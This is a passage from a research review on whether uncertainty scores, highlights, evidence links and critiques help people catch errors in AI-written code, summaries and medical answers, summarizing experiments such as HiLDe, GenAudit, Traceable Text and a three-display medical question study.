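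People's preferences can also fail to predict what helps them. The participants saw little use in a list of alternative tokens, since small changes are easy to type. Yet Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built a successful coding assistant, *HiLDe*, around such lists. For each token, a second language model judges whether the alternatives would change what the program does or only its style. The assistant then highlights the few places where the choice matters, lists the alternatives and explains how they differ. In a function that scrambles passwords before storing them, for example, it can offer a method that is harder to attack.

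Eighteen people, mostly students, used HiLDe for some security-related exercises and an ordinary assistant for others. With HiLDe, their code had significantly fewer vulnerabilities, and they caught and corrected significantly more of them. This is stronger evidence of better error detection than the first experiment provides, but the gain can't be attributed to token highlights alone. The explanations may account for most of the gain, especially as few participants had security training. The researchers had also chosen exercises that were likely to make the model write insecure code.

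### One confidence score for a completion

A score for a whole completion could help a programmer decide how carefully to read it. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, describe a policy in which a team reviews high-confidence code lightly, checks medium-confidence code carefully, and rejects the rest. This works only if high-confidence code is probably right. When they tested thousands of single-line completions, only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests, so nearly half of the code that received a light review under this policy would have been faulty.

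They measured calibration with the Brier score, B, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure). A skill score then compares B with the result of always predicting the overall pass rate, r:

skill = 1 − B / [r(1 − r)]

Skill is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the pass rate. For GPT-3.5, 33% of line completions passed, so the denominator is 0.22. The average token probability had a Brier score of 0.41 and a skill of −0.87, so a programmer would have done much better by assuming a 33% chance every time.

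Part of the problem is overconfidence, which Platt scaling can correct. This method fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to examples with known outcomes, then uses it to convert each raw score into a more realistic probability. It raised the skill of the average token probability from −0.87 to 0.08. But it normally leaves the completions in the same order, so it can't make a score better at separating good code from bad. After the same correction, verbalized confidence had a skill of zero on line completions.

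The correction also depends on the task. When Spiess and colleagues used a curve fitted to line completions on whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A better approach for line completion was to show GPT-3.5 similar, already tested examples before asking it to judge its own code, which raised skill from 0 to 0.15.

Koohestani and colleagues tested whether confidence predicted which suggestions developers would accept, using nearly 25 million suggestions shown in editors in the first half of 2025. Even after Platt scaling, confidence predicted acceptance no better than the average acceptance rate did, with a skill of −0.015. Fitting a separate curve for each developer raised the skill only to 0.02. Acceptance does not measure correctness, since people reject good code and accept bad code, but the result casts doubt on using confidence to choose which suggestions to show.

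Averaging over every token can also hide the one that matters. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that a single wrong operator can break a program. It therefore averages only the K highest token entropies, so that the score for the whole program reflects a local problem. Suppose one token in a 100-token program has an entropy of 3 bits and the others have 0.1. The average over all the tokens is only 0.13 bits, while the average of the top five is 0.68.

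Another option is to withhold weak completions. Some participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues preferred no suggestion to one covered in highlights. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) describes a system that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion and hides those likely to be rejected. Past data from 535 programmers showed that the system could have hidden many suggestions they rejected, but the researchers did not test how programmers would work with it. They also found that rewarding a system for acceptance can lower the quality of the suggestions it shows, which makes a high acceptance rate a risky target.

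Hiding a completion does less harm than deleting a claim from an answer, because the programmer can keep typing. But it doesn't help the programmer find errors in the completions that remain visible.

### Better scores for lines and tokens

The edit model in the 2022 experiment relied on people who had already corrected the code. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to predict the necessary corrections for new code. They had GPT-4o write programs and used stronger models to repair the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. A token counted as wrong if the repair changed it, and a line counted as wrong if it contained such a token. They then tested several scores:

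| Source of the score | AUROC for lines | AUROC for tokens | Skill for lines | Skill for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Agreement with five more samples | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Verbalized confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Probe on a small separate model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Probe on a larger separate model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

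The skill figures were calculated after Platt scaling. Generation probability was the weakest score at both levels, which fits its failure to help programmers. In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) had also found that comparing samples gave more accurate estimates than token probabilities. Their method treats each sample as a possible version of what the programmer wanted.

Most of the scores were slightly more accurate for lines than for tokens. So marking lines or blocks, as some programmers suggested as a compromise, need not reduce accuracy and may improve it. But the source of the score mattered much more than the level.

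The AUROCs may overstate how well the scores find an error within a program, because the researchers pooled lines from all the programs, and about 60% of the programs were entirely correct. Results on realistic code were mixed. For functions from popular GitHub projects, a small-model probe trained on other kinds of exercises had a skill of only 0.08 for lines and 0.03 for tokens. Agreement between samples did better, at 0.19 and 0.17.

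When the repair inserted missing code, they labeled the token immediately after the insertion as wrong. A probe trained on these labels could learn to react to a missing case like the one in the base-7 exercise, but it would mark code that might be correct.

Gros and Devanbu did not test their scores with programmers. They cite the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that accurate marks help, but the marks in that experiment came from people who had corrected the same programs. It is unknown whether marks with an AUROC of about 0.75 would also save time.

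### Large changes written by coding agents

Many programmers now review the work of coding agents, which can plan a task and edit many files before anyone looks at the result. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how the level of an uncertainty signal affects the number of bugs reviewers catch in such changes. The existing studies mainly concern preferences, trust and understanding.

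Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held a workshop with 17 practitioners, who considered trust the most dangerous problem in reviewing agents' work. Agents present all their code with equal confidence, so reviewers feel they have to check every line. Seven of the practitioners later helped design a tool with three views:

- **An overview** explains the whole change.
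- **A file view** rates the risk of each file and line, and displays red, yellow and green warnings from a second language model.
- **A chunk view** divides the change into the smallest sets of edits that a programmer can apply without breaking the program.

The risk ratings depend on how rarely people have changed a file or line in the past, so they indicate how dangerous an edit might be, not how uncertain the model was. A reviewer could use both kinds of information, because a model can have high confidence in a change to critical code or low confidence in a trivial one.

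In a survey, 43 practitioners watched a video demonstration and rated the chunk view 3.91 out of 5, the file view 3.69 and the overview 3.50. Many wanted coloured confidence marks on the chunks, which again suggests a preference for units larger than a token. But they did not use the tool themselves, and each view contained several features besides its warnings.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) comes closer to a comparison of levels. An AI reviewer gave one group only a verdict on whether to accept a change. A second group also got reasons, and a third got all of this plus highlighted code with explanations beside it. Trust was significantly higher in the third group than in the first, which could be harmful if people also trusted wrong verdicts more. The design doesn't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the explanations.

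A label on the whole change is the coarsest signal. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, labelled some code as written by a language model. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but didn't examine it more thoroughly. Such a label warns about the source in general and doesn't show whether this particular code is wrong.

Other tools reorganize a code change to make it easier to understand. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges edits by which functions call one another, and *Rasoi* (2026) shows changes to a program's structure as diagrams. Seven developers tried CG-Diff, but the researchers told them the study was about how they made sense of a change, not how many problems they found. Rasoi's users reported more confidence in their understanding of the code, but that doesn't show that they caught more bugs.

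AI reviewers can also direct people to specific problems. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewer identified, in its first five comments, 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change into the main code and 64.2% of those found afterwards. Both figures are above the tentative break-even recall of one half from the transcription data. But they cover only bugs that someone eventually found and leave out the time people would spend on false alarms. The AI reviewers were also less effective on larger changes, which are the hardest for people to check.

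## Summaries: flagging statements the source does not support

A person checking a summary usually has the original document, so a tool can compare the two and flag statements that the document doesn't support. Such a flag doesn't mean that the model was unsure. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, call a claim hallucinated if the source doesn't support it, even if other sources would.

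A model can be confident about something that isn't in the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI-written summary of a simulated patient record mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control." According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The blood test that could have shown worsening control had not been done yet.

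The summary contains no hedge, and token scores could easily miss the error. Doctors often raise a diabetes dose because control has worsened, so a model may give the words stating that reason a high probability whatever the record contains, though the actual probabilities are unknown. Comparing the sentence with the record reveals the error.

Conversely, a supported statement can get a low probability just because the model could have worded it differently, as with "teacher" and "schoolteacher".

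An unsupported statement can also be true. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a summary in which doctors were considering palliative care for a patient. The record contained nothing about this, but the attending physician regarded it as true. Flagging the statement as unsupported would have been correct, but could have misled a reader who took the flag to mean "false". If the source is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the mistake and isn't flagged.

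### GenAudit: flags, evidence and corrections together

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps reviewers check summaries against their source. For each summary sentence, a language model lists the source sentences that serve as evidence and rewrites the summary sentence to remove unsupported content. The tool marks the unsupported words in red, suggests replacements in green, and highlights the evidence when the user points at the sentence.

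The researchers first measured the tool's own accuracy on summaries that eight models had written of news articles, medical consultations and Reddit posts. About 4% of the words were wrong. Flag precision was 95%, far higher than in the transcription and translation studies, but flag recall was only 40%, ranging from 55% for news to 23% for Reddit posts. A setting that makes the tool suggest more edits raised recall to about 60% but lowered precision to 40%.

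The researchers then tested whether the tool helped people. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize news articles and plant subtle errors in the summaries by changing at most five or six words, for example by swapping one name in the article for another. The four people who did best among 23 on a qualifying test checked 96 summaries, half of them with the tool, and had three minutes for each.

The four reviewers found 62.2% of the errors without GenAudit and 79.4% with it (p < .02). Krishna and colleagues used a combination of precision and recall to choose the reviewers, but they do not report the reviewers' precision, so the reviewers may also have wrongly marked more text as errors when they had the tool.

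Four selected reviewers are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In the qualifying test, each candidate checked one summary with the tool and one without, so the selection may have favoured people who used the tool well. The time limit may also have made the tool more useful than it would be to reviewers with more time.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the flags, the evidence and the corrections, because reviewers got all three at once. But a rough calculation limits what the flags could have done alone. Reviewers without the tool missed 37.8% of the errors, so flagging an error could raise its chance of detection by at most 37.8 points. To produce the overall gain of 17.2 points, the flags would have had to cover at least 17.2/37.8, or 46%, of the planted errors. (This assumes that flagged and unflagged errors were equally easy to find unaided.)

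In the earlier accuracy test, the tool flagged only 29% of the wrong words in summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo. Either the tool was much better at catching planted errors, or the evidence helped reviewers find errors it hadn't flagged, but the published results don't show which.

A reviewer can accept a suggested correction without comparing it with the source, which raises recall even though the reviewer hasn't detected an error. In the accuracy test, annotators accepted 78% of the suggested replacements, so accepting all of them would also introduce some bad ones.

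### Evidence without a verdict

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links from summaries to their sources, without rating claims as right or wrong. A language model split each summary into short claims and matched each one to a passage in the source. When readers pointed at a claim, the display highlighted the matching passage. The only hint that the source didn't support a claim was that the claim might have no link.

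Twenty-one people took part, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, and the analysis covers the 20 who finished. They read medical notes with summaries by GPT-4 and answered multiple-choice questions in which they had to select every correct option. When a question concerned a point where the summary contradicted the note or went beyond it, participants answered correctly 70% of the time with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They also took less time with links (1.8 minutes against 2.9). On summaries that experts had verified, they answered correctly 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a smaller difference that was not significant.

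This is a very large effect, but it doesn't measure how many errors people would find by themselves. Each question directed the reader to the part of the summary that contained the problem, and the link then led to the relevant passage. Someone reviewing an ordinary summary first has to decide which claims to check. Without the links, participants got most answers wrong but were no less confident, so they may not have known when they needed to check.

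The links can also mislead. Medical experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a link to an unrelated passage may make a false claim look supported.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of supporting information in a larger experiment. They asked 162 online participants to check entries, such as a study's location or main finding, in a dataset that an AI system had compiled from three science news articles. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

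The published accuracy and acceptance rates make it possible to estimate how many wrong entries each group caught. If D is that share, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2D − 1)

The group with the full article had an accuracy of 85.7% and an acceptance of 71.5%, which gives a D of about 74%. The table lists the corresponding estimates for all three groups, with the sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) calculated from them.

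| Supporting information | Wrong entries caught | Right entries accepted | d′ | c | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% | 2.0 | −0.4 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 84% | 1.9 | −0.1 | 33 |
| Explanation | 41% | 98% | 1.8 | −1.2 | 25 |

People who saw explanations missed more than half of the wrong entries. They were only slightly worse than the other groups at telling correct entries from wrong ones, but they were much more willing to accept any entry. Overall accuracy did not show this shift because most entries were correct, and accepting all of them would have scored 70%.

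The result is limited evidence about explanations in general because the ones tested were one-sided. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every entry, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The model sometimes argued against a wrong entry anyway. A checker that actually looked for problems might have had a different effect.

The paragraphs saved time without a significant loss of accuracy, but they may not be enough for complex entries. When an entry was a list or a summary, people were more accurate with the full article than with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate with the full article than with the paragraphs, but not significantly so (p = .08). Three paragraphs can show where a study took place but may leave out part of a conclusion that draws on the whole article.

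### Critiques that look for faults

An explanation can also be a critique of the text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write short critiques of summaries. Paid labelers listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any with a click.

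A person had planted a subtle flaw in some of the summaries to mislead readers. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. They spent only slightly longer on the task with critiques, mainly because they wrote more.

Saunders and colleagues also checked for false criticism, which the GenAudit study did not report. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones, calculated from these figures, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

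Most of the criticisms that labelers submitted with help came directly from the model, and labelers edited only 15% of those they adopted. So the 45% partly reflects what the model found and labelers agreed with. Such help is useful in practice, but the result doesn't show that people searched the rest of the summary more effectively.

The critiques helped people detect errors and the explanations hindered them, although both were fluent text written by a model. This is probably because the critiques gave people something specific to check against the source, while the explanations gave them reasons to stop checking. However, the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison.

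### Claim-by-claim verdicts on many documents

Checking whether the sources support a summary is harder when it draws on dozens of documents. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a system that splits each summary sentence into claims, searches the sources for evidence, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.

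In one example, a sentence states that Hurricane Harvey intensified over unusually warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 storm. The system labels the claim about warm water as supported and the claim about the storm's category as contradicted, because one source describes a Category 4 storm.

Eighteen people used the system to answer questions about summaries of 60 documents. Everyone saw the same claim labels, and only the arrangement of the documents varied. Participants completed an average of 8.6 of the ten tasks correctly with either of two map-like layouts and 6.3 with a list.

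Nearly all of the improvement was in judging topics and relevance. When participants had to identify a contradicted claim, one layout had a 17-point advantage over the list (p = .046), but the overall test across layouts was not significant. The layouts did not differ significantly in how well participants identified unsupported claims. Because no group worked without labels, the study can't show whether claim labels help people find errors. Xu and colleagues encourage users to question the labels but did not measure how often people noticed a wrong one.

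### Overmarking when the source is long

People who check a text against its source can also flag statements that are correct. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels by comparing them with longer source texts. Experts rechecked 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32.

The problem was worse with longer sources. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't find a detail quickly, they marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged text search. Carelessness probably also contributed, since only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks.

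People who checked dataset entries using three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct entries, compared with 9% for people who had the full article. Some of those with three paragraphs may likewise have concluded that an entry was wrong because the paragraphs didn't contain the necessary detail.

A link to the right passage could reduce such false alarms by shortening the search, though none of these studies compared overmarking with and without links. Overmarking can also distort evaluations of flags. If researchers treat careless human marks as correct, a system that rightly leaves a supported statement unmarked is counted as missing an error.

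### One faithfulness score for a whole summary

A faithfulness score estimates how well the source supports a summary as a whole. George and Stuhlmüller split a summary into claims, have a language model estimate the probability that the source supports each one, and multiply the probabilities. The score falls as claims are added, so it would be unfair to use it to rank summaries of different lengths.

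In a test on 4,000 summaries, the method correctly classified 76% as faithful or unfaithful. Krishna and colleagues also used GenAudit to classify whole summaries, counting a summary as unfaithful if the tool suggested any edit. On another test set, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 75%, compared with human performance of 91%.

Scores this accurate could help an organization choose which summaries to review. Suppose 200 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and the detector correctly classifies 75% of the faulty summaries and 75% of the faithful ones. It flags 150 faulty summaries and 200 faithful ones. Of the 650 it doesn't flag, 50 contain an error, or about 8%, compared with 20% of the full set. Reviewing only the flagged summaries would reduce the number to review by 65% but leave a quarter of the faulty ones unchecked.

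Scores can also help developers compare models, since errors in individual scores matter less in an average over many summaries, though they can still bias it. When George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts, they agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they reduced their estimated error rates by a third.

Neither team gave reviewers its whole-summary score, so these tests don't show whether seeing it would change how carefully people read. The closest evidence is the translation experiment with physicians, where quality labels helped overall but often failed to flag dangerous errors. A high faithfulness score might similarly reassure readers about a summary that contains a serious error.

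### Omissions in clinical summaries

A summary can contain only supported statements and still leave out something important. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patient records. They mentioned missing information 46 times, but invented or wrong information only 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the model had summarized.

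These counts include only the problems that physicians noticed and chose to mention, so they probably understate both kinds of error. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could process only 8,192 tokens. Newer models can process far more of a record, but that alone would not prevent omissions like the one in the transplant case.

Kahl and colleagues also cite *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, in which 47% of 100 summaries omitted clinically relevant information. *For the record*, a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) of AI tools that turn consultations into notes, gives a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences in the notes and an omission rate of 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. The two rates are not directly comparable because the transcripts are usually longer than the notes.

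The difference affects estimates of how many errors a reviewer faces. For a consultation with a 200-sentence transcript and a 40-sentence note, the reported rates would imply about 0.6 hallucinated sentences and 6.9 omissions. The review classifies 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as capable of causing major harm, which would be about 0.3 and 1.2 per consultation. Dangerous omissions would therefore be about four times as common as dangerous hallucinations, even though each omission is less likely to be dangerous.

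O'Kane and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. The high omission counts are therefore a reason to check AI summaries, but they do not show that clinicians' summaries are more complete.

Both teams consider omissions harder to notice than false statements. A reviewer can check a statement by looking for support in the source. To find an omission, the reviewer has to go through the source, decide what matters and remember whether it is in the summary. The explanation is convincing, but neither publication gives detection rates that would show the size of the difference.

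Flagging words in a summary can't reveal what the summary omits, just as highlighted tokens couldn't reveal the missing case in the base-7 exercise. GenAudit, for example, suggests deleting or replacing words but doesn't look for missing content. Detecting omissions requires starting from the source and checking whether its content appears in the summary.

Traceable Text has a feature that could help readers notice omissions. When they hold down a key, it highlights every source passage linked to the summary, so the summary may have left out the passages that stay unhighlighted. The researchers didn't test whether the feature helped.

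Omissions are hard to flag usefully because a good summary leaves out most of its source. If 120 of the 200 transcript sentences have no counterpart in the note and only 7 of them matter, marking all 120 gives a flag precision of about 6% and may save the reviewer little effort compared with reading the whole transcript.

A useful signal therefore has to reflect importance as well as coverage. A checklist may be enough for information that every note should contain, such as allergies, but it probably wouldn't include one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. O'Kane and colleagues list checklist-style prompts and automatic flags for likely omissions as possible future features.

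The layouts that Xu and colleagues tested can reveal larger gaps in a summary. One of them places documents on similar subjects close together and puts each summary sentence near its sources. In a demonstration, a group of 26 science articles had no summary sentences nearby, which showed that the summary had largely ignored their subject. In the user study, the two map-like layouts raised the share of people who correctly identified the sources' topics by more than 70 percentage points. These layouts could help a reviewer notice that a summary omits a topic, but they are less likely to help when it omits a single fact from a patient's record.

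Written critiques have the best evidence so far for helping reviewers find omissions, because they can describe content that isn't there. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should have mentioned the setting was a video game. In their experiment, critiques increased comments about missing content more than any other kind of comment. The researchers did not report what share of all omissions the labelers found. The passages also were not medical records, where deciding what matters takes clinical knowledge.

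## Medical questions: one experiment that compared three levels

The experiments on transcripts, translations, code and summaries mostly tested one kind of signal at a time, so comparing levels across them also means comparing different tasks and people. Villavicencio and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison with an experiment, presented in June 2026, in which people answered medical questions with the help of a language model. Everyone read the same model answers, but one group saw no uncertainty signal, and the others saw one for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

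### Eight questions, half of them answered wrongly

The researchers recruited 275 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks and kept 192, with 48 in each group. None of the participants worked in medicine. Nearly all had a university degree, and more than half used language models every day.

Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, the same ones that Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, had used in an earlier experiment. The model's answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and stayed the same for every participant. Four were right, and these four were wrong:

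| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Uncertainty score for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did dupilumab receive FDA approval for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis? | No | Yes | 87% |
| Is there more antihistamine in Benadryl than Rhinocort? | No | Yes | 75% |
| Is deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella? | Yes | No | 42% |
| Is spironolactone an FDA-approved drug for treating acne? | Yes | No | 55% |

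The wrong answers were fluent and detailed. The one about spironolactone explained how the drug reduces acne and stated that regulators had approved it for that purpose. But one of the sources listed below it was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and off-label means regulators have not approved the use.

Participants saw the questions in random order. They could open the links in each answer or search the web in a panel beside it, and the researchers logged both. Participants then chose yes or no, rated their confidence in the model's answer and in their own, and reported what they had relied on. They didn't answer without the model first, so the measured agreement includes some that would have occurred anyway.

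### How the three displays worked

The answer score appeared as a horizontal bar with a percentage, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%". A longer red segment meant more uncertainty. The model supplied the percentage itself, so this was a form of verbalized confidence.

The step graph showed the answer as an interactive diagram that linked a central claim to several arguments supporting or attacking it. Each argument had its own uncertainty percentage. The model supplied these percentages too, and the researchers adjusted them with a method from earlier work on argument structure.

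Word shading was based on generation probabilities. Since a word may consist of several tokens, the researchers calculated each word's uncertainty as 1 minus its length-normalized probability. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 would have an uncertainty of 0.29. More uncertain words had a darker red background. Participants could point at a word to see its exact uncertainty, or move a slider to highlight only the words above a threshold they chose.

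Before the experiment, the researchers compared the three displays for each answer to check for obvious conflicts, such as low uncertainty for the whole answer but high uncertainty for every step. They did not select answers based on the quality of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted the signals to resemble those of real systems.

### Agreement, checking and confidence

The table gives the averages that Villavicencio and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no signal.

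| Average result | No signal | Answer score | Step graph | Word shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Reported relying on the model's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Confidence in the model's answer, out of 5 | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in their own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

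Word shading raised agreement with the model, though a designer would expect marking doubtful words to lower it. The step graph reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people with no signal, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Accuracy, time and overall opinions of the system did not differ significantly between groups.

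No display significantly increased checking. In comments after the experiment, 12 people with the step graph said they had not verified answers, compared with 5 with the answer score and 4 with word shading. One explained that "the AI tool summarized all key information." The researchers suggest that people treated the graph itself as a form of verification and so saw less need for outside sources.

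The reduction in checking is more certain than its size. In a separate analysis of the step-graph group, the estimated rate of link clicking was 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, both well below the 31.8% estimated for all answers. Such estimates can vary greatly when a few people click constantly and others never do. In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues used a similar statistical model and estimated rates of 3–7%, although participants had clicked links for 31–35% of the questions.

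The step graph and the answer score made people less sure of their own answers in general, but no better at sensing which ones were wrong. With the step graph, their confidence was 0.43 points lower than with no signal when the model was right, but only 0.27 points lower when it was wrong. With the answer score, it was about 0.2 points lower in both cases.

The finding about word shading is less secure than the findings about the step graph. The researchers compared three displays with no signal on ten measures taken after every question, and they describe no correction for the number of comparisons. Even if the displays had no effect, one or two of the 30 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. Six did. Four of these concern the step graph, and only one, the rise in agreement, concerns word shading.

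Most of the reported effects are also differences between having a signal and having none. The paper reports only two significant differences between levels. People said they used links more often with the answer score than with the step graph, and they were more confident in their own answers with word shading than with the step graph.

### How many wrong answers people caught

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer gives the right one, so accuracy on the four wrong answers is the error detection rate. The next table uses the raw averages that Villavicencio and colleagues published for right and wrong model answers. They did not calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, or bias (c), which is more negative the more readily people accept answers, right or wrong. The last two columns give rough estimates of both,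 calculated from the group averages.

| Signal | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 0.99 | −0.42 |
| Answer score | 76.8% | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Step graph | 81.6% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 0.89 | −0.46 |
| Word shading | 88.1% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.97 | −0.69 |

People with no signal caught the most errors, and people with word shading caught the fewest. The difference per person was small. People saw four wrong answers each and caught an average of 2.1 with no signal and 1.7 with word shading.

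The groups may not rank in this order outside this sample. The researchers tested whether the displays changed the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones, and found no significant interaction. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.20, as the researchers assumed when planning the study, the 11-point difference between no signal and word shading has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 24 points, which includes zero.

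The paper also gives a second set of rates, adjusted by the statistical model, in which the groups are closer together:

| Signal | Errors caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Answer score | 44.9% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Step graph | 48.1% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Word shading | 42.7% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

In both versions, people with word shading caught the fewest errors. Their d′ was about the same as with no signal, but their c was clearly more negative. Word shading therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, without much changing their ability to tell the two apart.

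Word shading did less well on confidence ratings. With no signal, people rated their confidence in the model's answer at 4.20 when it was right and 2.80 when it was wrong, a gap of 1.40 points. The gap was 0.96 with word shading, 0.82 with the answer score and 0.57 with the step graph. By this measure, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well with every display than with no signal, although the researchers again found no significant interaction.

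Whether accepting answers more readily is harmful depends on how often the model is right. People who saw word shading accepted 6.1 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no signal, but caught 11.1 points fewer of the wrong ones. If their behaviour stayed the same, word shading would increase the number of correct final answers whenever the model was right more than about 65% of the time (11.1/(6.1 + 11.1)). With the adjusted rates, that threshold is about 49%.

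In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 77% of the time. At that rate, the raw averages imply 77.4% correct final answers with word shading and 75.3% with no signal, even though word shading would let more of the model's errors through. A student practising for a quiz might accept that trade-off, but a patient deciding whether two drugs are safe together should not. In the experiment, half of the model's answers were wrong by design, which helped the researchers measure error detection but made accepting answers look riskier than it would be with a more accurate model.

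### An informative score that didn't help

Sensitivity was lowest with the answer score, which is surprising because the scores were fairly informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%. Among the right answers, the one about uveitis (an eye inflammation) had 52%, the one about fever and jock itch 21%, and the one about shingles 7%. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have caught three of the four errors, but would also have rejected the correct answer about uveitis. The people who saw these scores caught fewer than half of the errors.

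Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve partly because language models are often overconfident. That may apply to the other displays, but it doesn't explain this result well, since the model's reported uncertainty was above 50% for three of its four wrong answers.

Some participants may have misread the bar. Many apps use a long bar and a high percentage to show something good, so a hurried reader could mistake 87% uncertainty for 87% confidence. Such readers would accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones, as the group did overall. Compared with people who had no signal, the group also rated their confidence in the model 0.29 points higher when it was wrong and 0.29 points lower when it was right. The researchers did not test whether people understood the bar, so this is only a possible explanation. At least one participant read it correctly and described having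 to check an answer thoroughly because its uncertainty was about 50%.

A high uncertainty score is also strange on a yes-or-no answer. Taken literally, an 87% chance that "no" is wrong means an 87% chance that "yes" is right, so the model should have answered "yes". A participant who noticed this might reasonably have decided that the number meant something else. Other participants complained that they didn't understand how the system had determined its certainty, or that the certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

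The difference in d′ between the answer score and no signal is also imprecise. It is 0.41 with the raw averages (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.9, under the same assumption about correlated answers) and 0.30 with the adjusted rates. Group averages can also make a group look less sensitive than its members are if some accept nearly everything and others are much stricter. The answer score could have had this effect if people interpreted it in different ways.

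### Checking without finding the error

The step graph may have helped people decide which answers to check, even though they checked less overall. People who saw it searched the web for an estimated 15.7% of the right answers and 33.9% of the wrong ones, a significant difference. People with the answer score also reported using web searches more often when the model was wrong (51.2%) than when it was right (39.7%). The difference was not significant for people with word shading or no signal.

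This is weak evidence that the signals guided people's checking, because the questions that the model got wrong may have looked more doubtful anyway. People with no signal also reported more searches when the model was wrong (57.0%) than when it was right (48.3%). Despite the extra checking on wrong answers, people with either display didn't catch more errors than people with no signal.

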